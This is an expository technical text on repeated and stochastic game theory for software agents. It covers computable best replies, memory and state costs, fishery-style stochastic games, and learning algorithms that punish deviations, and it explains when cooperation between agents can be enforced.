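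Tit for tat has two states, and its map has three simple loops. Cooperating forever averages 3, defecting forever averages 1, and alternating between the two averages 2.5, so cooperation is a best reply. A best reply never needs more states than the automaton it answers, because the shortest route to the best loop, followed by the loop itself, visits each node at most once. *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (Muhammad and Joseph, 2026) credits this result to a 1988 paper by Dilip Abreu and Ariel Rubinstein. The seven-state automata in the earlier game between A and B give maps with only 14 arrows, so either agent could check almost instantly that it can't do better than comply.

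With several opponents, each node must record the state of every opponent's automaton. There are 49 nodes for two seven-state opponents, but about 8 × 10¹⁶ for twenty. Gilboa (1988), in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games*, proved that finding a best reply takes polynomial time if the number of players is fixed, but is hard otherwise.

Uncertainty about a single opponent has much the same effect. If the agent knows only that its opponent is using one of 20 automata with seven states each, it has to keep track of the state that each of them would be in. *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games* (Ben-Porath, 1990) showed that it is then hard, in general, to find a best reply or to check whether a given automaton is one. Both problems take polynomial time if there is a fixed limit on how many automata the opponent might be using.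 An agent that wants its threats to deter others therefore has a reason to use a small automaton and to tell everyone which one it is.

### Programs with no computable best reply

Every automaton has a best reply that is also an automaton, but Nachbar and Zame point out in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* that there may be no automaton that can find it. A general-purpose program can always find a best reply to an automaton, but it may not be able to find one if the opponent is also a general-purpose program.

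Vicki Knoblauch proved this for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with long-run average payoffs in 1994, and Nachbar and Zame proved a similar result for discounted payoffs in 1996. Dargaj and Simonsen give a construction for long-run averages in which the program and its best reply also form an equilibrium. Their construction works as follows in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

All possible programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The opponent, or tester, gives the agent test t in round 2ᵗ, so the first three tests come in rounds 2, 4 and 8. The right answer to test t depends on what program t does when it receives its own number as input. If it stops and outputs 0, the agent should cooperate in round 2ᵗ. If it stops with any other output, the agent should defect. If it never stops, either move is correct.

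The tester can set the tests without knowing the answers. In each round, it runs the first few programs on the list for a limited number of steps and compares the agent's past answers with the outputs of any programs that have stopped. If it finds a wrong answer, it defects forever. Otherwise, it cooperates as long as the agent does, ignoring the agent's moves in test rounds.

A best reply exists, which is to answer every test correctly and cooperate in all other rounds. This averages 3 because the tests are too rare to affect the average (only 19 in the first million rounds). A single wrong answer eventually brings the average down to 1 or less.

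But no program can get every answer right. For any program the agent runs, someone could write a second program that takes a number t, simulates the match up to round 2ᵗ, and outputs 1 if the agent cooperates in that round and 0 if it defects. This second program has a number on the list, say k. If it outputs 0 when given k, the agent defects on test k when the right answer is to cooperate. If it outputs 1, the agent cooperates when the right answer is to defect. The agent therefore fails test k in either case, and the tester eventually detects the failure.

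The loss is as large as it could be, but it comes very late. Program k contains the agent's whole program, so under any ordinary numbering k will have at least hundreds of digits, and the test takes place in round 2ᵏ. The loss is therefore negligible to an agent that discounts the future. Such an agent can in principle always compute an approximate best reply to a deterministic program by trying every sequence of moves up to the point where later rounds hardly matter. If γ is 0.9 and the agent accepts an error of 0.01, 59 rounds are enough. That still leaves about 6 × 10¹⁷ sequences to try, which may be too many in practice.

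Patient agents can't rely on approximation in the same way. According to Dargaj and Simonsen, Lance Fortnow and Duke Whang showed in 1994 that when payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma are long-run averages, every computable reply can do much worse than the best one, even against a program that runs in polynomial time.

Some programs have no best reply. Suppose the opponent defects until the agent first defects, in round t. After that, the opponent defects only in rounds whose number is a multiple of t + 1. An agent that first defects in round 9 and keeps defecting averages 4.6 per round in the long run, and one that waits until round 99 averages 4.96. Waiting longer always raises the average, but an agent that never defects gets 0.

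Dargaj and Simonsen also determined which two-player games have these problems. They consider only deterministic strategies, so the relevant threat level is the lowest payoff an opponent can hold the player to with one fixed action. A player can face a program with no computable best reply whenever the game offers the player any payoff above the threat level. Such a program can be part of an equilibrium exactly when the player has at least two actions and some equilibrium of the repeated game gives the player more than the threat level. This last condition holds in every game where the player has some cooperation to lose. Rock-paper-scissors meets neither payoff condition, because a player who can run the opponent's deterministic program can predict each move and win every round, and no payoff is higher than a win.

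Two agents can still cooperate by choosing strategies whose best replies are easy to find, such as cooperating until the other agent deviates and then defecting permanently. The construction shows only that agents can't expect to find a best reply to every program they might meet.

### Agents that can't count to the last round

Limited memory can also allow cooperation that would otherwise fail. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round, players with unlimited memory defect throughout, by the backward reasoning described at the start. But a player with too little memory to count the rounds can't defect only in the last one, because it can't tell when that round has arrived.

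Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds, and each player has to use an automaton with at most 99 states. Both use the two-state automaton that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Each player earns 300 by cooperating throughout. Defecting only in round 100 would earn 302, but that takes 100 states. An automaton with 99 states facing constant cooperation must have returned to an earlier state by round 100, so if it has cooperated 99 times, it will cooperate again. It can first defect no later than round 99. Defecting then earns 294 from the first 98 rounds, 5 in round 99 and 1 in round 100, for a total of 300, which is no more than cooperating earns. The two automata are therefore in equilibrium.

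This depends on the severity of the punishment. Against tit for tat, a 50-state automaton that defects in every fiftieth round would earn 301.

Cooperation can survive even when the automata are large enough to count the rounds. Neyman surveys the results in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*. He showed in 1985 that for any whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and both players' limits lie between T^(1/k) and Tᵏ states, some equilibrium has payoffs within 1/k of full cooperation. In 1994, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis gave a version that requires only the smaller of the two limits to be less than exponential in T. The result no longer holds when both limits are exponential in T with a large enough exponent, because the players can then carry out any strategy.

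Muhammad and Joseph report that Nimrod Megiddo and Avi Wigderson obtained cooperation in 1986 using Turing machines of limited size, which are closer to ordinary programs than automata are.

When the automata can count to T, the equilibrium strategies have to use up their spare memory. According to Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, the players in these equilibria make random moves for a while and then have to remember them, which takes many states. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* criticises this way of "exhausting" the machine because any noise will break a pattern that takes all of a player's memory to follow.

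Counting states also makes memory limits seem more severe than they are. An automaton that remembers every move its opponent has made in a 100-round game needs about 10³⁰ states, but a computer can record which state it is in with 100 bits. Keeping count of the rounds takes only seven. A gigabyte is about eight billion bits, so an agent with that much memory would be constrained only in a game with many billions of rounds. Memory limits therefore probably won't keep software agents cooperating if they know when their dealings will end.

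### When the punishers have more memory

Differences in memory also affect how harshly agents can punish each other. In matching pennies, an automaton can protect itself by drawing a long sequence of moves at random before play and then repeating it. Neyman reports Ben-Porath's finding that a slightly larger opponent gains nothing from its extra memory in the long run, but an exponentially larger one can work out the smaller one's strategy and win almost every round.

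With three players, extra memory can replace the secret coin. If the punishers in the H/T game have much more memory than player 3, they can follow a fixed sequence that is too long and irregular for player 3's automaton to track, both playing H in some rounds and both playing T in the others. Neyman's results imply that suitable sequences hold player 3 to about 1/2, its correlated threat value. The punishers don't need encryption or a secret sequence, because the result covers every automaton of player 3's size, including one designed by somebody who knows the sequence.

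If player 3 has m states, the sequence has to be much longer than m log m. That is easy to arrange against an automaton with 1,000 states, but not against an ordinary program, which could store the rule that generates the sequence and use it to compute each move. Against such a program, the punishers would need the shared secret seed again.

### Threats that cost memory to keep

So far, memory has been limited but not penalized. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Ariel Rubinstein, 1986) adds a tiny penalty in every round for each state of a player's automaton, whether or not the player uses it. Players care about their average payoff first and use the number of states only to break ties.

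Even a small fee for each state in a player's automaton destroys the simplest cooperative equilibrium, in which each player cooperates until the other defects. Neither player ever enters its punishment state, so either can save the fee by deleting that state. This leaves an automaton that always cooperates, and the other player then does better to defect. Rubinstein compares the deleted state to social institutions that decay because nobody uses them.

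A threat can survive if the players also use the punishment states for something else. Suppose both automata start by defecting a fixed number of times, as a kind of password, and then cooperate. If either player defects after that, the other goes back to the start and cooperates again only after the password is repeated. Neither player can delete its defecting states before play begins, because it needs them to give the password.

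Once the players have exchanged passwords, though, they no longer need those states. Rubinstein therefore proposed a stricter test, semi-perfect equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by replacing its automaton at any point during actual play. Mutual cooperation fails this test because once both players are cooperating forever, each would switch to an automaton that only cooperates, and each would then want to exploit the other.

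Besides mutual defection, the only pattern that passes the test is one in which the players take turns defecting while the other cooperates. Rubinstein showed that in the repeating part of a semi-perfect equilibrium, whenever one player changes its action, the other does too. If only one changed, the other would be keeping an extra state just to count rounds, and it could delete that state and use the first player's change as its signal. This leaves either the turn-taking pattern or a mixture of mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which he rules out by a separate argument.

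### How high can the cost be?

Rubinstein's penalty for each state is vanishingly small. Muhammad and Joseph instead deduct a fixed positive amount λ per state in every round, so a player's total payoff is its long-run average payoff minus λ times its number of states.

With a two-round password, each automaton has three states, and two copies earn 3 − 3λ each. The most tempting alternative is the one-state automaton that always defects. It gives the password by accident, then defects on a cooperator, and has to start again, so its payoffs are 1, 1, 5, 1, 1, 5 and so on. That averages 7/3, or 7/3 − λ after paying for one state. Keeping to the agreement is at least as good when

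3 − 3λ ≥ 7/3 − λ, or λ ≤ 1/3.

For a password of N rounds, the same comparison gives

λ ≤ (2N − 2)/(N(N + 1)).

Each extra round in the password makes the punishment harsher but adds a state, and each state has a cost. A one-round password is too short to deter defection at any positive cost per state. Passwords of two or three rounds sustain cooperation at costs up to 1/3, and a four-round password only up to 0.3. Muhammad and Joseph prove that no pair of automata can sustain mutual cooperation at a cost above 1/3.

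Taking turns can remain an equilibrium at higher values of λ. In one example, each automaton has a cooperating state and a defecting state, and the players start in opposite ones. An automaton that has just cooperated defects next. One that has just defected cooperates next if the other player cooperated, and otherwise keeps defecting. The players get 5 and 0 in alternate rounds, so each averages 2.5 − 2λ after subtracting λ for each state. Switching to always cooperating would give a player 3 and 0 in alternate rounds, or 1.5 − λ on average, and switching to always defecting would give 1 − λ. Neither switch helps if λ is at most 1. Taking turns is also semi-perfect, because the players use the defecting state both to take their turn and to punish, so they never have a chance to delete it.

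| Cost per state (λ) | What can survive besides mutual defection |
|---|---|
| 0 | Everything the folk theorem allows with finite automata |
| Above 0, up to 1/3 | Mutual cooperation after a password (Nash equilibrium only), and taking turns |
| Above 1/3, up to 1 | Taking turns, but not mutual cooperation |
| Above 1, up to 2 | Nothing known |
| Above 2 | Nothing |

Muhammad and Joseph conjecture that mutual defection is the only equilibrium above 1. They have proved this for semi-perfect equilibrium only above 1.5, and for Nash equilibrium only above 2. A computer search through all pairs of automata with up to two states, and some with three, found no counterexample.

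Any positive cost also limits the size of the automata, which rules out some of the agreements that the folk theorem allows. At a cost of 0.1, no equilibrium can use more than 41 states, so only finitely many agreements are possible.

A penalty of a third of a point per state is a ninth of what a cooperating player earns in a round. Storing one more instruction would reduce a real agent's earnings by far less. The failure of the semi-perfect test could be more serious because it happens with any penalty, however small. But it depends on an agent's owner deleting a punishment rule to save a few bytes, and on the other agent noticing and taking advantage. An owner with any doubt about the other agent would probably keep the rule.

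### What the agents pay for

The loss of cooperation depends on details of these models. Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, let players choose their automata at random and proved that this restores the full range of folk-theorem payoffs. An earlier version (Hernández and Solan, 2010) specifies that the result holds in the limit as the cost of memory goes to zero. Randomness may help because a player unsure which automaton it faces has a reason to keep a response it might need.

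It also matters which kind of complexity is penalised. Ho simulated automata playing a Prisoner's Dilemma of fixed length, and they evolved to cooperate from a population that mostly defected. Cooperation broke down when Ho penalised the automata for their size, but not when the penalty was for switching between states. This makes sense because two cooperating automata can keep a punishment state without ever switching to it.

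Halpern and Pass describe a case in which deducting points for memory use leads players to cooperate. Their players receive the opponent's last move as an input, so tit for tat needs no memory. In a game with a known number of rounds N, the best reply to tit for tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, but that requires keeping count. Defecting in the last round gains 2 points, which are worth only 2γᴺ at the start of the game, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.9 and 100 rounds, that is about 0.00005, so even a tiny deduction for memory outweighs the gain. Two players using tit for tat are then in equilibrium. The proof needs γ to be above 1/2 and uses harsher payoffs than the usual ones, with −3 for mutual defection and −5 for cooperating with a defector. If only one player loses points for using memory, that player uses tit for tat and the other defects in the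 last round.

In Rubinstein's model, tit for tat has two states, and players who are cooperating with each other never use one of them. The strategy is therefore penalized too heavily for its complexity to be worth using in his model, but is not penalized at all in the other model. Before applying either result to real agents, one would have to know whether looking up the other agent's last move takes more or fewer computing resources than keeping count of the rounds.

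In a recent simulation, the energy needed for computing directly discouraged a kind of defection. *Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) describes 16,384 short programs, initially random bytes, that met in pairs and could copy themselves over each other. Every instruction used one unit of energy. One instruction let a program steal energy from its partner, but a fifth of the stolen energy was wasted. Stealing gave a program more energy in any single encounter, yet the programs that evolved stole little. Theft drained the energy that a pair needed to run, and in a separate test without mutations, programs that stole heavily could run out before they finished copying themselves. The low level of theft is a weak form of cooperation, because programs that never stole still overwrote their partners. It involved no threats, and the programs could not remember earlier encounters.

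### Games that lose their equilibria

When computation costs something, an agent may reasonably choose not to work out the right answer. Halpern and Pass give the example of a player who gets $2 for correctly saying whether a large number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and gets $1 for giving up. The player should do the calculation if the number is small, but for a large enough number the calculation costs more than the extra dollar a correct answer earns, so giving up is the best reply.

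With two players, such costs can leave a game with no equilibrium. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors, running a program that always makes the same choice reduces a player's payoff by 1, and running one that randomises reduces it by 2. A player who randomises could instead always play the action that does best against the opponent's strategy. This would earn at least as much before computation costs and reduce those costs by 1, so neither player randomises in equilibrium. But if both make fixed choices, at least one of them could do better by switching to the action that beats the other's.

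This could also be a problem for punishers. In the H/T game, the threat works only because player 3 can't predict what the punishers will do. If randomising takes more computation than playing a fixed action, each punisher has a reason to play a fixed action instead, and player 3 can then guess right every time. The rewards that Fudenberg and Maskin use to keep punishers indifferent between their actions would also have to make up for the extra computation, which is difficult if the others can't see whether a punisher is randomising.

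Rock-paper-scissors can also lose its equilibrium when programs aren't penalized for using randomness. Suppose a program is penalized only for steps beyond its first 10,000, and its only source of randomness is a fair coin. No fixed number of tosses can produce three exactly equal probabilities, because the number of possible results is a power of two, which isn't divisible by three. A program can toss the coin twice, assign three of the four results to rock, paper and scissors, and try again after the fourth, but it might need more than 10,000 steps. So there is again no exact equilibrium. This hardly matters in practice, since the chance of getting no answer in 5,000 attempts is about 1 in 10³⁰¹⁰ and the players can therefore come extremely close to an equilibrium.

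Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium always exists if randomising carries no penalty and the players choose from a finite set of programs. Software agents need so little computation to generate random bits that a game that penalises randomising is probably unrealistic for them.

The work of switching programs can also make an agreement more stable. If that work takes more than ε off a player's payoff, an ε-equilibrium becomes an exact equilibrium. Halpern and Pass find this most convincing when the recommended program is free, for example on a web page, and any other takes work to write. In the trading game, player 2 could gain almost 0.01 by ignoring a one-round boycott, but it would have no reason to switch if the work involved outweighed that gain. This protection gets weaker as AI models make new programs easier to write, and an owner who runs the same agent in thousands of games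 has to make the change only once.

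## Does enforcement survive when the game moves between states?

In every game so far, the payoff table stayed the same from one round to the next. But agents' actions often change the payoffs in later rounds, for example by depleting a stock, moving a market price or using up a budget. Game theorists model this as a stochastic game, which has a set of states, each with its own payoff table. The current state and the players' actions determine the probability of each possible next state. A repeated game is a stochastic game with only one state.

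### A fishery with two states

Suppose two agents share a fishery whose stock is either full or low. In each round, each agent either holds back or overfishes.

| | Stock full | Stock low |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 0 each |
| One overfishes | 5 for that agent, 0 for the other | 2.5 for that agent, 0 for the other |
| Both overfish | 1 each | 1 each |

If both agents hold back, the stock is full in the next round with probability 0.8 and low with probability 0.2. If either overfishes, it will be low. When the stock is full, the payoffs are those of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The threat value is 1 in both states, because an agent can get at least 1 a round by always overfishing, and its opponent can hold it to at most 1 by doing the same.

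The agents agree to always hold back, and to overfish forever if anyone breaks the agreement. Holding back brings an average of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 in every later round. With a discount factor γ of 0.6, the per-round averages are as follows.

| | Hold back | Cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Stock full | 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2.4 = 2.64 | 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6 |
| Stock low | 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 2.4 = 1.44 | 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.6 |

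The agents would keep the agreement while the stock is full but break it when the stock is low, because holding back then means giving up the whole catch. Both can foresee this. Once the stock is low, they will both overfish, it will never recover, and each will get 1 a round. An agreement to hold back only until then has a value v that satisfies

v = 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × (0.8v + 0.2 × 1),

so v is about 2.54. This is less than the 2.6 from cheating, so the agents overfish from the first round, although a γ of 0.6 is enough for cooperation in the ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

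The agents can hold back in both states only if γ is at least about 0.641. If γ is between 0.625 and 0.641, they can cooperate until the first bad year, which comes after five rounds on average.

Slower recovery would also weaken the punishment. If a low stock recovered with probability 0.5 instead of 0.8, an agent with a γ of 0.6 would lose about 1.27 per later round by cheating when the stock is full, but only 0.83 by cheating when it is low.

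### Two players and a game that restarts

In Munoz de Cote and Littman's extension of the fast two-player method, each round is a whole stochastic game. It begins in a fixed starting state and continues after each step with probability γ. When it ends, the players start another, and they care about their average payoff per round over infinitely many rounds. A round could be a fishing season, provided the stock is full again when the next one starts.

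A program can't simply list every strategy in a payoff table. With 20 states and two actions in each, a player has over a million strategies even if it always takes the same action in a given state. Munoz de Cote and Littman work with the states directly instead.

Their algorithm first computes each player's threat value by solving a zero-sum stochastic game. It gives each state a provisional value, then treats the state as a one-shot zero-sum game in which each outcome is worth its immediate payoff plus γ times the provisional value of the next state. Solving these games gives better provisional values, and each pass multiplies the remaining error by at most γ. The algorithm also keeps the punisher's strategy to use as a threat.

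Next it looks for the egalitarian point, which maximises the smaller of the players' advantages over their threat values. It treats the players as a single decision maker who maximises w times A's payoff plus 1 − w times B's. This is an ordinary planning problem, solvable in polynomial time, because there is no opponent. Setting w to 1 gives A's best outcome, and setting it to 0 gives B's. If the favoured player still has the smaller advantage in either outcome, that outcome is the egalitarian point.

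Otherwise the point lies between them. The algorithm chooses the w at which the two outcomes score equally and solves the planning problem again. The new outcome replaces the one that favours the same player. The part of the payoff diagram left to search is a triangle, and each step at least halves its area. With payoffs up to 100 and an allowed error of 0.01, 28 steps are enough. The players then alternate between the last two outcomes in the right proportion, and each carries out its threat if the other deviates.

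The result is an approximate equilibrium, because exact equilibria can require irrational numbers. The players can make the error ε as small as they like, and the running time is polynomial in 1/ε.

Munoz de Cote and Littman tested the algorithm on small grids, including one modelled on the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent could race for a shared goal nearby or walk further to its own. If both raced, each averaged 46.5. Under the algorithm, each averaged 88.8. One agent walked to the shared goal and waited beside it until the other reached its private goal, and they swapped roles in the next round. The researchers had expected the algorithm to send both agents to their own goals, with racing for the shared one as a threat.

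The method needs a known game, two players and extreme patience between rounds. It also assumes that the game restarts, which may be the most restrictive assumption because it prevents a cheater from causing lasting damage. The two-state fishery has no restart, so the method doesn't apply to it.

### Which games keep the folk theorem

In *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, Dutta (1995) proved that sufficiently patient players can still sustain the usual range of payoffs in games that never restart, under certain conditions. *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* (2014) lists these conditions. The long-run payoffs that players can reach and their long-run threat values must not depend on the starting state. The set of reachable payoffs must also have full dimension, which lets the players reward one player without rewarding the others equally.

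Irreducible games always meet the first two conditions. *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2009) defines a game as irreducible if no single player can prevent any state from being reached. The fishery is not irreducible, because either agent can keep the stock low forever by overfishing, but it still meets Dutta's conditions. Agents who hold back will eventually restore a low stock, so the starting state doesn't affect what they can achieve in the long run, and the threat value is 1 in both states. Agents can therefore sustain the agreement if they are patient enough.

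Patience may not help agents cooperate if the game can enter a state that it never leaves. Fudenberg and Yamamoto point out that any one-shot game can be the first round of a stochastic game with such a state. If two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma once and then receive fixed payments forever, they will defect, however patient they are.

A permanent change of state can also serve as the punishment. *Value-Set Iteration* (Gan and Majumdar, 2025) gives an example in which the game ends permanently as soon as anyone defects, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when the discount factor γ is 2/3. The effect of a permanent change on enforcement depends on whether it hurts the defector or prevents the other agents from punishing it.

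*Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues, 2009; final version 2011) extends Dutta's result to players who can't see each other's actions, provided those actions leave enough statistical evidence in public signals or in the next state. In one of its examples, one of two players is in charge each round and either gives each player 1 or gives the other player 3 and keeps nothing. The player in charge stays there with probability 0.9 after giving away 3, and with probability 0.1 after the even split. The other player can't see the choice, but both see who is in charge next, and patient players can get as close as they like to the average of 1.5 each that they would earn by always giving away 3. If both choices led to the same probabilities, the players could sustain only 1 each. *Stochastic Games with Hidden States* (Yamamoto, 2014) proves a folk theorem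 for players who see each other's actions but get only noisy public information about the state.

These theorems show what patient players can sustain, but not how quickly agents can find the strategies.

### Agents that look only at the current state

Researchers often look for stationary strategies, in which each player's action depends on the current state but not on how the players reached it. These strategies are short to write down, and every discounted stochastic game has an equilibrium in which every player uses one.

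A stationary strategy can punish cheating only if cheating changes the state. In the fishery, "hold back while the stock is full and overfish once it is low" is a stationary equilibrium if γ is at least 0.625, but the first bad year ends cooperation even if nobody has cheated. "Always hold back" is never an equilibrium, however patient the agents are. If one agent overfished whenever the stock was low, the other would still hold back, so the first would keep the stock low and get 2.5 every round. Complying is worth less than 2.4. With γ at 0.9 and a full stock, the stationary plan is worth about 1.71 a round, while the agreement backed by a memory of past cheating is worth 2.46.

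Stationary equilibria are also hard to find. A one-shot game is a special case with only one state, so finding a stationary Nash equilibrium is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game. In the kibitzer game, players who shared a secret avoided this difficulty by using a coarse correlated equilibrium, which linear programming finds quickly. This no longer works with several states. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) proves that finding even an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard when there are two players who take turns and the allowed error is fixed. For equilibria that need to hold only on average over starting states, the proof assumes the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture discussed earlier.

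*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) showed that the hardness does not come from players taking turns, which leaves them no simultaneous choices to coordinate. The problem remains PPAD-hard when both players act in every state and affect the payoffs, but only one of them controls how the state changes. In these games, a random seed drawn once at the start makes the problem easy again. Each player uses the seed to choose a whole stationary strategy, and ordinary no-regret algorithms can find a suitable lottery over such strategies. Because the seed links what the players do in different rounds, their combined plan no longer depends on the state alone.

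Adding players makes exact stationary equilibria harder to compute. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (Hansen and Nie, 2025) shows this for games in which players take turns. When the payoffs and probabilities are rational numbers, a two-player game always has a stationary equilibrium that is also rational, but some three-player games have only one stationary equilibrium, and it is irrational. With four players, finding an exact stationary equilibrium is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a given number, a problem not known to be in NP.

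### What a memory of past play adds

If strategies may also depend on the round number, some approximate equilibrium is easy to find. Daskalakis and colleagues note that a program can pick a distant last round, choose a coarse correlated equilibrium there and work backwards. But this method may miss a cooperative equilibrium. In Gan and Majumdar's game, working backwards from a last round of defection leads to mutual defection, however distant that round is, although cooperation is also an equilibrium of the endless game.

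Gan and Majumdar find good equilibria with a program that keeps, for each state, a set of payoffs that a coordinator might promise the agents from then on. Each set starts with every conceivable payoff. The program keeps a payoff only if some recommended actions, together with promises still in the next states' sets, would deliver it and give every agent a reason to obey. To deter disobedience, the coordinator threatens a low future payoff, such as 1 a round in the fishery. The program repeats this check until it removes no more payoffs. The sets have to start too large because, in the game that ends on defection, a program that started with only a payoff of 0 would never find cooperation.

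The program rounds payoffs to a grid, so the equilibrium it finds is nearly optimal, and agents can gain at most a little by disobeying it. The program runs in polynomial time when the number of agents is fixed, but approximating the best stationary equilibrium is NP-hard even with two agents and at most four actions each.

The bound on grid points per state grows exponentially with the number of agents. With γ at 0.9 and tolerances of a tenth of the payoff range, it is about 8 million for two agents, 1.7 billion for three and 7 × 10¹³ for five. Gan and Majumdar remove the exponential growth for games in which only a few players act in each state. But with the same γ and tolerances, the bound on their faster method includes the number of states raised to roughly the 64th power, so the method isn't practical as it stands.

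The method also relies on a coordinator who sends each agent a private recommendation in every round. Agents without a trusted coordinator would need a cryptographic replacement.

### When a coalition punishes on a graph

A designer may want to know whether a game has an equilibrium that gives each player a payoff within an acceptable range. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2025) studies this question for any number of players who take turns moving a token around a graph. If one player deviates, all the others can punish it together. In the basic model, players never move at the same time and nothing is random, so the punishers don't need secret randomness.

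Brice rules out empty threats by calculating what the player to move can demand in each state. The other players try to keep that player's payoff low, but may use only punishments that meet their own demands. Raising one player's demand can therefore rule out a punishment and raise another player's demand. The subgame-perfect equilibria correspond to sets of demands that this calculation leaves unchanged. When payoffs are long-run averages, Brice proves that the smallest such demands are numbers of manageable length, which helps show that the problem is in NP.

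How hard the designer's question is depends heavily on what the players want.

| What the players care about | Does an acceptable equilibrium exist? |
|---|---|
| Long-run average payoff, without randomising | NP-complete |
| Long-run average payoff, with randomising | Undecidable (for Nash equilibria) |
| Discounted total payoff | Nobody knows whether it is decidable |
| Never letting a reserve run out | Undecidable |

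A problem is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case. The problem is undecidable for players who must keep a reserve above zero because their reserves can act as the memory of a general-purpose computer. The discounted case is at least as hard as an old open problem about whether a discounted sum can hit a target exactly. Agents that tolerate small errors may not need to solve that open problem, and Gan and Majumdar's algorithm handles discounted payoffs approximately.

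Repeated games are stochastic games with one state, so the hardness results for threats and equilibria in repeated games also apply to stochastic games in which three or more players move at once. For games with a coordinator and a compact description, Gan and Majumdar leave open whether a program can find even one correlated equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of agents.

The shared-secret punishment that Halpern and colleagues designed for repeated games doesn't carry over directly to games that move between states. In the version with credible threats, their proof relies on the players resuming the plan where they left off once the punishment ends. In a fishery, the stock would be low after a punishment, and the agreement is weakest when the stock is low. If the punishers could communicate only through their moves, exchanging keys would also take them hundreds of rounds, during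 which a cheater could keep depleting the stock.

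## Does enforcement survive when agents must learn the game?

So far the agents have known the payoff table. An agent that enters an unfamiliar market may not know what its actions will earn for itself or its competitors. It then has trouble punishing others, because it doesn't know what would hurt them. It also has trouble avoiding punishment, because it may have to defect to learn what defecting earns, and a partner that answers any defection by defecting forever will do so even if the defection was an experiment.

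The agents could agree on a way of learning and treat any departure from it as cheating. This works only if no owner can gain by installing a different learning algorithm. Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz formalized this requirement in 2002 as an efficient learning equilibrium, in which the learning algorithms themselves are in equilibrium, whichever game the agents are playing. Within a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the game, agents that follow the algorithms must earn about as much as in a Nash equilibrium, and any gain from cheating must disappear. Such algorithms exist if the agents see each other's actions and payoffs, but not always if they see only the actions.

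### Why ordinary learning rules invite cheating

Fictitious play, a well-known learning rule, always chooses the best reply to the other player's past actions, weighted by how often each occurred. In the earlier game, the payoffs to A and B were 6 and 2 for Up–Left, 0 and 5 for Up–Right, 0 and 0 for Down–Left, and 3 and 1 for Down–Right. If both players use fictitious play, B always plays Right, A learns to play Down, and they get 3 and 1.

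B can do much better against an A that learns this way. A prefers Up as long as B has played Left more than a third of the time. If B plays Left in the first 34 of every 100 rounds and Right in the other 66, A keeps playing Up. B then averages 3.98 instead of 1, while A averages 2.04, barely more than its threat value.

Bajaj, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games*, measure this weakness as the ratio of the most a player can earn by abandoning a learning rule to what it earns by following the rule. Here the ratio is nearly 4. They prove that it can be arbitrarily large, depending on the game, for both fictitious play and regret matching, another standard rule. Neither rule retaliates, so a player that knows its opponent is using one of them can steer that opponent's play.

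### Exploring on a schedule, then punishing

Bajaj and colleagues repair both rules by adding punishment. Their two agents start without knowing either payoff table, but each sees both actions and both payoffs after every round. Each agent's objective is its long-run average payoff.

In the repaired version of fictitious play, the agents first go through the payoff table one entry at a time in a fixed order. This takes four rounds in the game between A and B, and 2,500 rounds if each player has 50 actions. Because the order is fixed, each agent can tell the other's honest experiments from cheating. Once they know the table, the agents use fictitious play, and each can calculate what the other should do next. If either does something else, the other holds it to its threat value from then on.

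A player might also cheat before the table is complete. The punisher then chooses its own actions uniformly at random until it has seen every payoff that at least one of the deviator's actions can yield. Next, it fills in 0 for every payoff it has not seen and computes the harshest punishment for that table. Using 0 is safe because the model assumes that all payoffs are positive. The punisher recalculates whenever it sees a new payoff.

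Ignorance of this kind helps a deviator only a limited amount. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the punisher fills in zero for every entry it hasn't seen. The deviator can beat the punishment only by hitting one of those entries, and the punisher then knows that entry for good. With 50 actions each, this can happen at most 2,500 times, so after 250,000 rounds it has added at most 0.01 to the deviator's expected average payoff. The number of rounds needed grows in proportion to the size of the table, so it is polynomial, but an agent that discounts the future would need a discount factor γ of about 0.999996 for these gains to matter as little.

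Cheating is harder to detect with regret matching because the algorithm randomises. The agents have to keep their probabilities fixed for a stretch of rounds, then check whether the other agent's moves fit the probabilities it should have used. The tolerance shrinks with each stretch, so a cheater can deviate less without being caught, but the stretches get longer. With the settings in Bajaj and colleagues' experiments, the tenth stretch takes about 1,000 rounds and the hundredth about 127,000.

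Their theorems guarantee that a player can't gain in the long run by cheating if following the rule earns each player at least the lowest payoff an opponent could hold it to with a single fixed action. In simulations of three randomly generated games, a player that followed fictitious play earned 25.3, 34 and 66. Cheating raised these payoffs to 99.3, 42 and 72 against the ordinary rule, but lowered them to 1.2, 27.5 and 41.4 against the repaired one.

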